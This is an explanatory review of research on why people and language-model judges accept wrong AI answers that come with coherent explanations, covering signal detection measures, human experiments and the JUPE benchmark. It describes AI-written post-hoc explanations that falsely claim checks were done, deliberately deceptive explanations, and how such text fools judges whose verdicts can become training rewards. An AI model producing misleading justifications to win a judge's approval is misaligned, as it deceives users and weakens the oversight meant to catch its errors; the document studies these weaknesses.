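# Why people and AI judges accept wrong answers that come with coherent explanations

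## What does it mean for a judge to reward a coherent wrong answer?

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually explain their answers. The person or AI system judging whether an answer is right reads the explanation along with it. Research on both kinds of judges has found that a coherent explanation often makes them more likely to accept answers, including wrong ones.

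In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked a small language model, Qwen3-8B, who the girl is in the Green Day song "21 Guns". The correct answer is Lisa Stelly, who appears in the music video, but the model answered Amanda Kessel. In the reasoning before its answer, the model put the song on the wrong album, supposed that a fan had taken part in the video shoot, gave that fan a name and a connection with the band, and settled on that name. If the reader accepts the early mistakes, the rest of the reasoning is fairly coherent. Other language models then had to mark the answer right or wrong without knowing the correct one, and the weaker models marked it right after reading the reasoning.

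*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stark example of a judge reversing its verdict. Given the same image and question, a model called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" when the answer stood alone and "definitely correct" when the same answer came with a plausible explanation.

### Who judges, and what the verdicts feed

A judge here is any person or model that decides whether an AI's answer is correct. Most are ordinary users, who may not think of themselves as judges. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a treatment plan, the security of a piece of software or a legal filing can depend on their judgment. In one incident, lawyers submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. Professional training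 evidently does not remove the problem, particularly when nobody has time to check.

AI developers also pay people to rate or compare answers. They use these preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the kinds of answer people rated highly. Human rating is slow and expensive, so developers and researchers now give much of the work to a model judge, a language model instructed to assess another model's output. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists code review, content moderation and compliance review among the tasks that organisations already give to model judges.

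The consequences of a mistaken verdict depend on how it is used. A user may act on it once. In a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, the verdicts add up to a score, and a judge that accepts wrong answers makes the tested model look better than it is. In training, the verdict can serve as the reward, so the model may learn to produce more answers like the ones the judge wrongly accepted.

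This matters most when the judge has no reference answer (a known correct answer to compare with the one being judged). A judge who knows that the name is Lisa Stelly can ignore the story about the fan, but a judge who doesn't know has to decide partly from that story.

### Right answers, coherent explanations and honest reports

An explanation is text offered in support of an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) use the word in this everyday sense in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, and they point out that the reasons an explanation gives for why an answer is correct need not be the reasons why the model produced it. Readers easily confuse three separate questions: whether the answer is right, whether its explanation is coherent, and whether the explanation reports how the model reached the answer.

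A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. A post-hoc explanation is one that a model writes after the answer is already fixed. Cai and colleagues produced post-hoc explanations by giving a model an image, a question and an answer, and instructing it to write "as if you arrived at the answer yourself". The resulting text reads like an account of how the model found the answer, even though the model was given it.

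Chen and colleagues built their explanations from a template. One explanation for recommending a restaurant above the user's budget includes the sentence "I specifically re-examined the budget evidence", although no such check took place. Reasoning traces look more trustworthy because they come before the answer, but they too can differ from the computation that produced it. Even an accurate trace may record faulty reasoning.

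Coherence is how well the parts of an account fit together. It differs from good writing, as ratings collected by Cai and colleagues show. Four people scored a sample of explanations from 1 to 5 for readability and for coherence, meaning whether the text read as reasoning for the answer "regardless of whether that answer is correct". Reasoning traces averaged 4.81 for readability and 4.67 for coherence. When the researchers attached a trace from a different question in the same field, readability fell only to 4.08, while coherence fell to 1.88. There were only about a dozen items of each kind, but the gap is wide.

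The one firm logical link between coherence and truth is that an inconsistent answer must contain a false statement. Kim and colleagues define an inconsistency as a set of statements that cannot be true at the same time. In one of their sessions, ChatGPT stated that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that each city had hosted twice. A reader can tell that at least one of those statements is false without knowing anything about the Olympics. A consistent answer can still be wrong, because false statements don't always contradict each other.

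A judge can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer because the reasoning behind it is faulty. Tu and colleagues note that developers mostly train reasoning models on whether the final answer is correct, without directly supervising the steps. A model can therefore reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

### Overreliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that this is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is a state of mind. A user who has little faith in a chatbot may still copy its answer when short of time. The opposite failure, underreliance, means rejecting help that was good.

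By definition, researchers can measure overreliance only on wrong answers. If they count how often people agree with an AI overall, they mix welcome agreement with unwelcome agreement, and the mixture depends heavily on how often the AI is right. In a small preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, sixteen people each answered three questions with the help of ChatGPT. Its first reply was right in 34 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13, and they ended up agreeing in 9. Overall, they agreed in 42 of 47 cases, or about 89%, with an assistant that was right about 72% of the time. That overall rate does not look alarming because it obscures how often participants agreed with wrong answers. The 9 out of 13 is alarming, though the researchers rightly warn against drawing statistical conclusions from so few cases.

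Showing a judge the reasoning can raise its overall accuracy even as it accepts more wrong answers. Tu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B judge 500 answers to school-level mathematics problems, of which 470 (94%) were correct. The published percentages imply that the judge accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers when it saw only the answers, and 26 when it also saw the reasoning. The share of its verdicts that were right still rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, because it accepted almost every answer in a set where most were correct.

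### How well a judge sees, and where it sets its bar

Describing a judge requires two rates. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers it rejects. When an explanation lowers both, as in the mathematics example, the judge may have become better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may simply have become more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

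Signal detection theory separates the two. Psychologists use it wherever someone has to tell two kinds of thing apart, and Cai and colleagues take their measures from a standard guide, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. In this theory, every answer gives the judge a stronger or weaker impression that it is right. Right answers tend to give stronger impressions than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The judge sets a threshold, accepts the answers above it and rejects those below.

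In the simplest version, the impressions in each group follow a bell curve and both curves are equally wide. The function z then turns a rejection rate into a position. It gives the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has the stated share of the curve below it. A rate of 50% has a z of 0, a rate of about 84% has a z of 1, and a rate of about 16% has a z of −1. So z(correct rejection rate) is the height of the bar above the centre of the wrong answers, and z(false rejection rate) is its height above the centre of the right answers, which is negative when the bar lies below that centre. Two measures follow:

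d′ = z(correct rejection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = ½ [z(correct rejection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The subtraction cancels out the position of the bar and leaves the distance between the two centres. This distance is called discriminability, d′ (read "d-prime"), and it measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, wherever it sets its bar. The average gives the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the centres, which is called the decision criterion, c. When c is zero, the judge is as likely to pass a wrong answer as to reject a right one. A lower c means the judge accepts answers more readily.

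To illustrate what the measures detect, suppose a judge sees 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Answers alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 100 | 70 | 55 |
| Right answers rejected, of 100 | 20 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 72% |
| z(correct rejection rate) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| z(false rejection rate) | −0.84 | −1.23 |
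| d′ (from unrounded values) | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| c | −0.16 | −0.55 |

Accuracy falls by three points, which could easily pass for noise in a real study. Discriminability barely changes, but the criterion drops by about 0.4, and the number of wrong answers accepted rises from 30 to 45. The fall in accuracy is small because the judge also accepts nine more right answers, which partly offset the extra errors. If there were nine right answers for every wrong one, the same shift in the judge's behavior would raise its accuracy from 79% to nearly 86%.

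A benchmark score based on these verdicts would rise from 55% to 67%, even though the true figure is 50%. Anyone who knows error rates like these can use them to correct the score.

Whether the lower bar is a mistake depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, the explanations prevent nine wrongful rejections but lead the judge to accept fifteen more wrong answers. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that is worthwhile only if a wrongful rejection does at least five-thirds as much harm as accepting a wrong answer. This might be true for a film recommendation, but almost certainly not for a drug dose. In either case, the explanations have not helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones, which is the usual reason for asking for them.

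The two measures also point to different remedies. As Chen and colleagues argue, poor discriminability calls for a more capable judge, whereas a misplaced criterion calls for adjusting how much the judge demands. Their own experiment is a warning against assuming which way the bar will move. Detailed accounts of checking made some of their model judges reject more correct work, in a setting where evidence against the wrong answers was always on view. Pooled accuracy fell from 80% to 70% and hardly any wrong answers got through. (They define c with the opposite sign, so in their paper a lower value means readier rejection.)

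The bell curves behind d′ and c are an assumption. Also, z is infinite at rates of 0% and 100%, so researchers have to adjust those rates slightly before computing either measure. For both reasons, any report of results should include the two rejection rates alongside d′ and c.

### The comparison with courts

Courts have long faced a version of this problem. Jurors have to settle questions of fact without a reference answer, largely from accounts by people who want to be believed. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people organise the evidence into a story and favour the verdict whose story is most coherent. Legal systems therefore have safeguards against convincing but false stories. Some rules require corroboration, which is support from a source whose errors do not depend on the claim or its author. Other rules exclude information that would sway the jury more than inform it. The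 opposing side presents its own case and attacks the first one, and in criminal trials the prosecution has to meet a demanding standard of proof. In signal detection terms, a stricter standard of proof raises c, the threshold for accepting a claim, but does not improve d′, the ability to tell true accounts from false ones. Corroboration and an opposing case are supposed to improve d′. People who run an AI evaluation can test whether they do so for AI answers by including questions whose answers are already known and counting the judge's errors, which trial courts can rarely do.

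## Do explanations lead people to accept wrong AI answers?

Several research teams have shown people right and wrong AI answers, some with an explanation and some without, to questions whose correct answers were already known. In most of these experiments, people were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with an explanation. The increase tends to be modest, and is usually smaller than the effect of seeing an AI answer rather than none.

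The effect of an AI's answer is easy to confuse with the effect of its explanation. Researchers can measure the first by comparing people who work alone with people who see only the answer, and the second by comparing people who see only the answer with people who see the same answer and an explanation. Many experiments make only one of these comparisons, so readers may attribute to the explanation an effect that the answer would have had on its own.

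### The same answers with and without reasons

Kim and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of answers with and without explanations. After their small preliminary study, they recruited 308 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants saw responses from "Theta", an AI system the researchers had invented. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water.

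Theta's answer was either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations (a 2×2×2 design) once, on a randomly chosen question, so differences between the combinations can't come from differences between groups of people.

The researchers wanted questions that people would need help with, so they wrote 32 based on two National Geographic children's books of odd facts, tested them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. They then had ChatGPT write post-hoc explanations of why the right answer to each question was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. Each response was a single paragraph of fewer than 180 words. The researchers deleted everything after the answer to make the version without an explanation. They gave participants no feedback and asked them not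 to search the web. Participants did not know that Theta was wrong half the time.

The table shows the results for responses without links. Accuracy, d′ and c follow from Kim and colleagues' agreement rates.

| | Bare answer | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Participants' accuracy overall | 44.5% | 47.7% |
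| d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| c | −0.61 | −0.86 |

The explanations lowered the threshold for accepting an answer by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The negative d′ means that wrong answers were accepted more readily than right ones. This results from how the researchers chose the questions, because when most people get a question wrong, the wrong answer is usually the one that sounds plausible.

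Participants' accuracy went up slightly, because explanations increased agreement with right answers more than with wrong ones. At these rates, explanations would improve accuracy for any assistant that is right more than about 30% of the time, but they would also lead people to accept 46 more wrong answers in every thousand.

When the response had no links, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. That rise is small for an experiment of this size and on its own could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval is roughly −2 to +11 points if the responses are treated as independent. When the response included links, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. Combining the two sets gives an increase from about 73% to 80%, with an interval of roughly 2 to 11 points. In Kim and colleagues' own statistical model, explanations clearly increased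 agreement with right answers, and the increase for wrong answers was not significantly different.

Participants' ratings suggest that they couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the justification for explained answers 5.52 on average when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, their confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7, and the share who wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%. In ordinary use, the drop in follow-up questions could matter as much as the agreement rate, since asking one is among the few ways a user might uncover a mistake.

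Asking for more explanation may not help much either. In the second half of the preliminary study, participants returned to the same questions and could ask ChatGPT to explain its answer step by step or say why it might be wrong. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence went up in 19 cases and down in 8. With only sixteen participants, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that further discussion can reassure people without correcting their answers.

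Most of the agreement with wrong answers did not depend on the explanation. In the pilot, more than half of the people chose the wrong answer with no AI involved. In the main experiment, 78.2% agreed with a wrong answer given without an explanation, and adding one raised agreement by less than five percentage points. The pilot is only a rough baseline because the main experiment had no condition without AI. Still, what people already found plausible seems to have mattered most, followed by the AI's answer and then its explanation.

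### Explanations that contradict themselves

Kim and colleagues found inconsistencies in three of ChatGPT's explanations for the 12 wrong answers. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Another stated that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third stated that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, but later mentioned echidnas, which also lay eggs.

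Across responses with and without links, participants agreed with the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent, 69.7% when the explanation was inconsistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. Agreement was about ten points higher with a consistent explanation than with none, but no higher with an inconsistent one. In written comments, 19 participants mentioned going against Theta when it contradicted itself.

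This is the experiment's most direct evidence that coherence matters, but it is weak. The researchers found the inconsistencies in the explanations for three questions rather than creating them, and participants may simply have found the wrong answers to those questions less believable. A stronger test would pair the same wrong answer with a consistent explanation for some people and an inconsistent one for others.

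In all three cases, the detail that contradicts the wrong answer also reveals the right one. For example, anyone who compares 64% with 83% can see that the answer is lungs. Some participants may therefore have rejected the wrong answer because the explanation was inconsistent, and others because it gave them the correct fact. Even with the decisive figures or facts in front of them, about seven in ten people still chose the wrong answer.

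### Wrong verdicts on headlines and trivia

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants saw each question only together with Theta's answer. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) recorded what people believed before and after they saw an AI's verdict. Its 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true") (23,840 observations in total), and after each rating they saw the AI's verdict and could revise their answer.

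About half the participants rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. In each group, some saw only a verdict ("This is true" or "This is false"), while others also saw an explanation. About half the verdicts were wrong. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the explanations, and the researchers selected from its output to test explanations at their best. For the true headline "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland", the wrong verdict came with a claim that he had never visited troops there.

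The researchers call the wrong verdicts and their explanations deceptive because they had the model argue for conclusions they knew were false. Participants saw only a wrong verdict and the reasons given for it, so the results should also apply when an AI reaches a wrong verdict by mistake and explains it in the same way.

When the AI labelled a false headline true, the verdict alone raised belief in the headline by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and an explanation raised it by another 0.32. When the AI labelled a true headline false, the verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the explanation increased the verdict's effect by a little under half.

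For trivia, the explanation had no detectable added effect. Its effect on belief in false statements was 0.01 points, compared with 1.19 for the bare wrong verdict. The researchers suggest that people have less invested in trivia and will take an AI's word for it. Participants also reported knowing less about the false trivia statements than about the false headlines. A simpler possibility is that the bare verdict had already changed people's beliefs so much that an explanation could add little.

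Another reason for caution about the trivia result is that the preprint mislabels one of its examples. It lists the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and it labels as deceptive an explanation that correctly says black boxes are bright orange. If other test items contain similar errors, any difference between right and wrong explanations would be harder to detect.

The version published the following year, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), reports 589 participants and 11,780 observations, which matches the half of the experiment that used headlines. Its abstract doesn't mention trivia, so anyone who relies on it will think the effect is more general than the full data suggest.

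Both versions also claim that explanations for wrong verdicts are more persuasive than those for right ones. In the preprint, explanations for wrong verdicts moved people's ratings by 0.40 points more on true headlines and 0.29 more on false ones. The researchers did not preregister this comparison, and it may be weak evidence about persuasiveness. A person who already rates a true headline as probably true has little room to move when the AI agrees, and much more when it disagrees. A wrong verdict could therefore change ratings more even if its explanation were no more convincing.

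Defects in the reasoning seemed to weaken its effect, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically invalid if it could be true even if the verdict was false. Invalid explanations were 0.35 points less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines. Danry and colleagues found no significant difference for true headlines or for false trivia.

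### When judges have evidence of their own

When a question is about an obscure fact, a judge has little to judge by except the AI's answer. In many real decisions, the judge also has the evidence behind the answer, and might use an explanation to check the answer against that evidence. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested 320 people from Prolific on a task of this kind.

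Each participant read a table of facts about a person and made a prediction. Some predicted whether a student had passed a course, given details such as study time and parents' education. Others predicted whether an adult in census data earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right for roughly two thirds of the students and three quarters of the adults. A quarter of the participants saw only this prediction. The rest also saw an explanation in one of three styles, from neutral to extremely persuasive. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

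Explanations made people follow the AI's predictions more often, whether those predictions were right or wrong. The effect was small, with the type of explanation accounting for about 3% of the variation in how often people followed them. Participants' accuracy did not change significantly, which may have been because the extra agreement with right predictions roughly offset the extra agreement with wrong ones. With only 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small gain or loss in accuracy. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive explanations also seemed to make people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

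People in this experiment followed wrong predictions more often when the predictions came with reasons, even though they had the relevant facts in front of them and received constant feedback. The feedback makes the result more worrying, since people outside the lab seldom find out so quickly that they have accepted a wrong answer.

Screening new ideas is a harder case because no one knows the correct answers. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 228 evaluators and 48 real proposals for improving health equity. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only an AI's recommendation, and others saw a recommendation with a written rationale. Comparing these groups separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative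 AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), lists the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community screeners and names GPT-4 as the source of the advice.

Evaluators made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendations without explanations than when they worked alone. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reports that adding a rationale removed this benefit, even though evaluators followed the explained recommendations more often. Evaluators who saw rationales were less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong, according to iStart's press report on the study, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*.

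Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations would strengthen human oversight of AI. In a working-paper version covering 3,002 screening decisions, they found that people relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, and they connect this result to the mental load of assessing many proposals quickly. This account is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing rushed and unhurried evaluators.

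Overreliance on AI can also lead evaluators to reject too much. In the screening experiment, Lane and colleagues found signs that the rationales led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. If an AI recommends rejecting a good idea and explains why, an evaluator who accepts the recommendation turns the idea down, so relying more on the AI can make screening tougher for applicants.

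### What advice does with hardly any reasons

Accuracy dropped much more in an experiment that barely used explanations. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Everyone answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always say they didn't know.

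The researchers chose details that seldom appear in online text because they wanted the AI to be wrong. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, failed almost every time, so people who accepted its answers were not sensibly deferring to a reliable assistant. This also means we can't use the results to estimate how much AI access harms accuracy in general. Several leading models the researchers tried often got five of the six questions right.

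In the three largest experiments, when no money was at stake, people working alone answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, got about 45% wrong, and declined to answer about 28%. People with access to the AI answered 9.2% correctly, got about 89% wrong, and declined to answer only about 1%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 29.6 out of 100 without the AI to 75.9 with it.

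Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In some conditions, participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. With these incentives, they consulted the AI less often when they had the choice, and those with access to it were right 14% to 17% of the time, depending on the experiment. People working alone with the same incentives were right 27% to 33% of the time.

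The replies that participants saw contained little explanation, so these results are not evidence that fluent explanations persuade people. In the first experiment, the researchers instructed the model to answer briefly. The other four experiments used 18 of its stored replies, three for each question, each one or two sentences long and all printed in the paper's supplement. One simply states that the team wears blue. Most repeat the answer with some added detail, such as that a character's pet monkey is a female capuchin. A few offer something like a reason, such as that a crocodile figurehead on a pirate ship "ties into the film's Egyptian setting".

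None of the five experiments included a condition in which people saw only the answer, so they measure the effect of short, confident advice but not how much the added detail contributed. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. They also acknowledge that people might trust the AI, or might see less downside to committing to an answer once they have one, and that their data can't separate these possibilities.

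The score of 9.2% is close to what participants would get by copying the stored replies. The researchers describe these replies as incorrect, but their answer key accepts "green" for the colour of a cartoon turtle, which is one of the replies. It also accepts "white" for the football uniform, and another reply says white with dark blue trim. A participant who copied every reply would therefore score between 6% and 11%, depending on how they worded the uniform answer. People didn't need a persuasive argument to give up answers they might have reached on their own.

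### How large is the effect?

The studies measure different things, so their results don't share a common measure. Comparing the effect of the advice with the effect of the explanation still shows which has more influence.

| Study and task | Effect of the advice alone | Effect of adding an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: wrong answers to hard factual questions, no links | Choice of the wrong answer rose from over 50% (pilot) to 78.2% | Rose further, to 82.8% |
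| Danry and colleagues: false headlines labelled true | Belief rose by 0.71 points out of 5 | Rose by a further 0.32 |
| Danry and colleagues: false trivia labelled true | Belief rose by 1.19 points | No detectable change (0.01) |
| Marusich and colleagues: predictions about people | Not tested | People followed right and wrong predictions more often; accuracy unchanged |
| Lane and colleagues: screening innovations | Better decisions | More compliance; the benefit disappeared |
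| Marcoccia and colleagues: film details | Wrong answers rose from about 45% to 89% | Not tested |

In experiments that measure both effects on wrong answers, the AI's answer alone had a larger effect than the added explanation. On tasks with known answers, the explanation's effect ranged from undetectable to about ten percentage points, which was the difference between no explanation and a consistent one in Kim and colleagues' data. The explanation added least where the answer alone had the strongest effect, as in Danry and colleagues' trivia task. If people already accept a wrong answer without an explanation, adding one can't increase overreliance much.

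A small average effect can still have large consequences. If a million users see a wrong answer, a five-percentage-point increase in the acceptance rate means 50,000 more people accept it. The screening experiment also suggests that a modest shift in compliance can cancel the benefit of having the AI, though the quality of a screening decision is harder to measure than the accuracy of a factual answer.

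### The judges and tasks nobody has tested

The most important gap in these experiments is that none had specialists check factual answers in their own field, as a doctor checks a proposed diagnosis or a programmer checks code. Four of the five research teams recruited members of the public online. The screening experiment included 72 experts, but they judged how promising new ideas were.

Expertise could make people either less or more likely to accept a wrong answer that comes with an explanation. Kim and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to people who know enough to engage with the content of an explanation. A specialist has a better chance of noticing a false step. But people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after Danry and colleagues showed them an explanation for it. Higher scores on a test of reflective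 thinking gave no significant protection either. Feeling knowledgeable about a headline is very different from having medical training, though, so the result is weak evidence about real experts.

The studies also don't include the professional raters whom AI developers pay. These raters may assess hundreds of answers a week, following guidelines on what to look for. Practice might make them harder to impress, but it might also encourage them to rely on quick signs of quality, as Lane and colleagues suspect their hurried screeners did.

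The tasks are also narrow. Most participants chose between two options, rated a single sentence or named one detail from a film. Nobody had to check a long proof, a contract or a program, where the explanation may run to pages and one bad step can ruin the result. For long answers, reading the explanation may be the only practical way to check the work, which could make the explanation both more useful and more dangerous. Except in Kim and colleagues' preliminary study, participants also saw fixed responses, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a user questions an AI that keeps defending its mistake.

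The systems in these experiments were wrong far more often than the ones people now use for everyday questions. Theta was wrong half the time, as were the verdicts in Danry and colleagues' study, and the film advice was wrong almost every time. People who use an assistant that is usually right have good reason to trust it and get little practice in catching its errors. The explanations came from GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer models are more capable. Even when a current model's answer is wrong, its explanation may contain fewer inconsistencies of the kind that alerted some of Kim and colleagues' participants.

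## Do explanations lead model judges to accept wrong answers?

Like people, most model judges accept more wrong answers when they can read an explanation, and in the experiments so far the effect is often stronger in models. A few strong judges become stricter instead, so they reject more wrong answers but also many right ones. Neither reaction usually makes a judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

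Models also allow a cleaner test than people do, because a model can judge the same answer with and without an explanation and not remember its first judgment. A person will remember the answer the second time, so researchers have to spread the different versions over different people or questions.

### One answer, several explanations

Cai and colleagues used this in a benchmark called JUPE (short for "judge under plausible explanation"). Its main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered them, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. The wrong answers were its own mistakes, on questions that a stronger model could answer when given time to reason.

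Fourteen models that can read images then judged every answer. Eight were open models, which anyone can download, and six were proprietary models from Google and OpenAI. They saw the image and question but no reference answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". For each question, the image and answer stayed the same while the accompanying text varied. The judges saw the answer alone, with a post-hoc explanation of 80 to 100 words, or with the reasoning trace that GPT-5.4 mini had written along with its answer. In two control conditions, the answer came with either a generic text that could accompany any answer or a trace from a different question in the same field.

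The table gives the averages for the 14 judges, with changes in c and d′ measured against the answer alone.

| | Answer alone | Post-hoc explanation | Reasoning trace | Generic text | Borrowed trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 45.5% | 74.5% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 25.1% | 54.0% |
| Change in c | – | −0.39 | −0.45 | +0.08 | +0.95 |
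| Change in d′ | – | +0.04 | +0.09 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

The judges accepted 58% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 70–71% with a post-hoc explanation or a reasoning trace. Explanations written to persuade were no more convincing than plain ones. With explanations, the judges also rejected about half as many right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points from 58.3%.

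The drop in c of about 0.4 is clear and appeared in 12 of the 14 judges. It is larger than the quarter of a standard deviation in Kim and colleagues' experiment with people, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The result for d′ is less certain. For post-hoc explanations, the 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26. The average rejection rates imply a d′ of only about 0.5 for answers alone, so the interval includes both a useful gain and a serious loss.

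After a plausible explanation was added, judges also accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had first called "definitely incorrect". Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because judges are not perfectly consistent and any added text can change their verdicts. The generic text reversed 10% of the same verdicts, which gives an idea of how many would have.

JUPE may understate the effect in ordinary use. Its judges received the answer and the explanation in separate, labelled fields, while chatbots usually combine them. When Cai and colleagues merged the two fields for six of the open models, a post-hoc explanation raised the average rating of wrong answers by 23 points out of 100, compared with 14 in the original layout.

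Four people checked the answer key for a sample of 59 questions and found about 93% of the reference answers correct, so a few of the "wrong" answers were probably right. This makes the judges look somewhat worse than they are, but it can't explain the differences between columns, because the same answers appear in all of them.

### What the controls rule out

A judge might accept more answers simply because it sees more text, or because an answer with reasons looks more professional. The generic text tests this. It speaks of "key visual elements" and "a coherent interpretation" without naming anything in the image. If the mere presence of an explanation were enough, acceptance should have gone up. It went down slightly. (The text ends by claiming only "moderate confidence", which may account for some of that.)

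The borrowed traces had a much larger effect than the real explanations, and in the opposite direction. A judge might see a question about national income next to reasoning about the burden of disease in Tajikistan. All 14 judges became stricter, and on average they rejected more than half of the right answers, even though they still had the image that proved those answers right. The judges treated the mismatch between the reasoning and the answer as evidence against the answer.

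Real explanations and borrowed traces therefore moved the threshold in opposite directions, and neither clearly changed d′. The judges responded to how coherent the explanation was with the answer, although their task was to assess how well the answer fitted the image.

Texts that supported their answer more strongly did not have a larger effect on the judges. Cai and colleagues used a separate language model to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each text implied its answer. Post-hoc explanations scored 0.70 and reasoning traces 0.49, yet the two had nearly the same effect. To have this effect, explanations seem to need only enough specific support to read as reasons for their answer.

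Explanations made judges more likely to accept answers even without the real image. The researchers gave 11 of the judges a blank image instead. Without explanations, these judges rejected 60% of the wrong answers and 54% of the right ones. With post-hoc explanations, they rejected 37% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. The explanations described details of a picture the judges could not see, and the judges accepted many of the answers on that basis. Seeing the real images did help judges tell right answers from wrong ones, since d′ was nearly always higher with them.

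### The two judges that resisted

The effect varied widely between models. When wrong answers came with explanations, the open models' rate of rejecting them fell by about 20 points on average. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models and rose for the other two.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger of the two, rejected 61.5% of wrong answers shown alone, 67.7% with a post-hoc explanation and 63.5% with a reasoning trace. Its threshold rose by about 0.1 with every type of text, including the generic one, and it reacted less than any other judge to the borrowed traces. The content of the explanations seems to have had little effect on its judgments, which protected it from misleading explanations but also meant it gained nothing from them.

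GPT-5.6 Luna told right answers from wrong ones better when it read post-hoc explanations, but this is weak evidence that it learned from them. It rejected 38.5% of wrong answers, up from 28.1%, and 16.7% of right answers, down from 22.6%, so its d′ rose by 0.50. Its d′ also rose by 0.29 with the generic text, which contained nothing to learn from. There were only 96 wrong answers, so the increase in correct rejections amounts to ten answers, and the researchers ran this model with some randomness in its output.

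A second set of questions makes Luna's resistance look less dependable. It has 120 questions about everyday photographs, each with one right and one wrong answer, and Grok 4.6 wrote the explanations. Averaged over the 12 judges tested, correct rejections fell from 73.0% to 57.5% with explanations, and false rejections fell from 13.7% to 4.0%. This time both rates also fell for Luna, from 75.0% to 70.8% and from 14.2% to 7.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct rejections fell only slightly, from 92.5% to 90.8%.

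Judges that were good at answering the questions could still be misled by explanations. Gemini 3 Flash answered 73.9% of the main set correctly, the most of any judge, compared with only 47.2% for Luna. Yet the rate at which Gemini correctly rejected wrong answers fell by 8 points with post-hoc explanations and by 10 with reasoning traces.

### Questions the judges could answer themselves

A judge that doesn't know the answer has some reason to rely on an explanation. To rule out this reason, Cai and colleagues used 70 easy questions, of which the judges got 93% right on average when they answered directly. GPT-5.4 mini invented a plausible wrong answer to each question, and the explanations were the persuasive kind.

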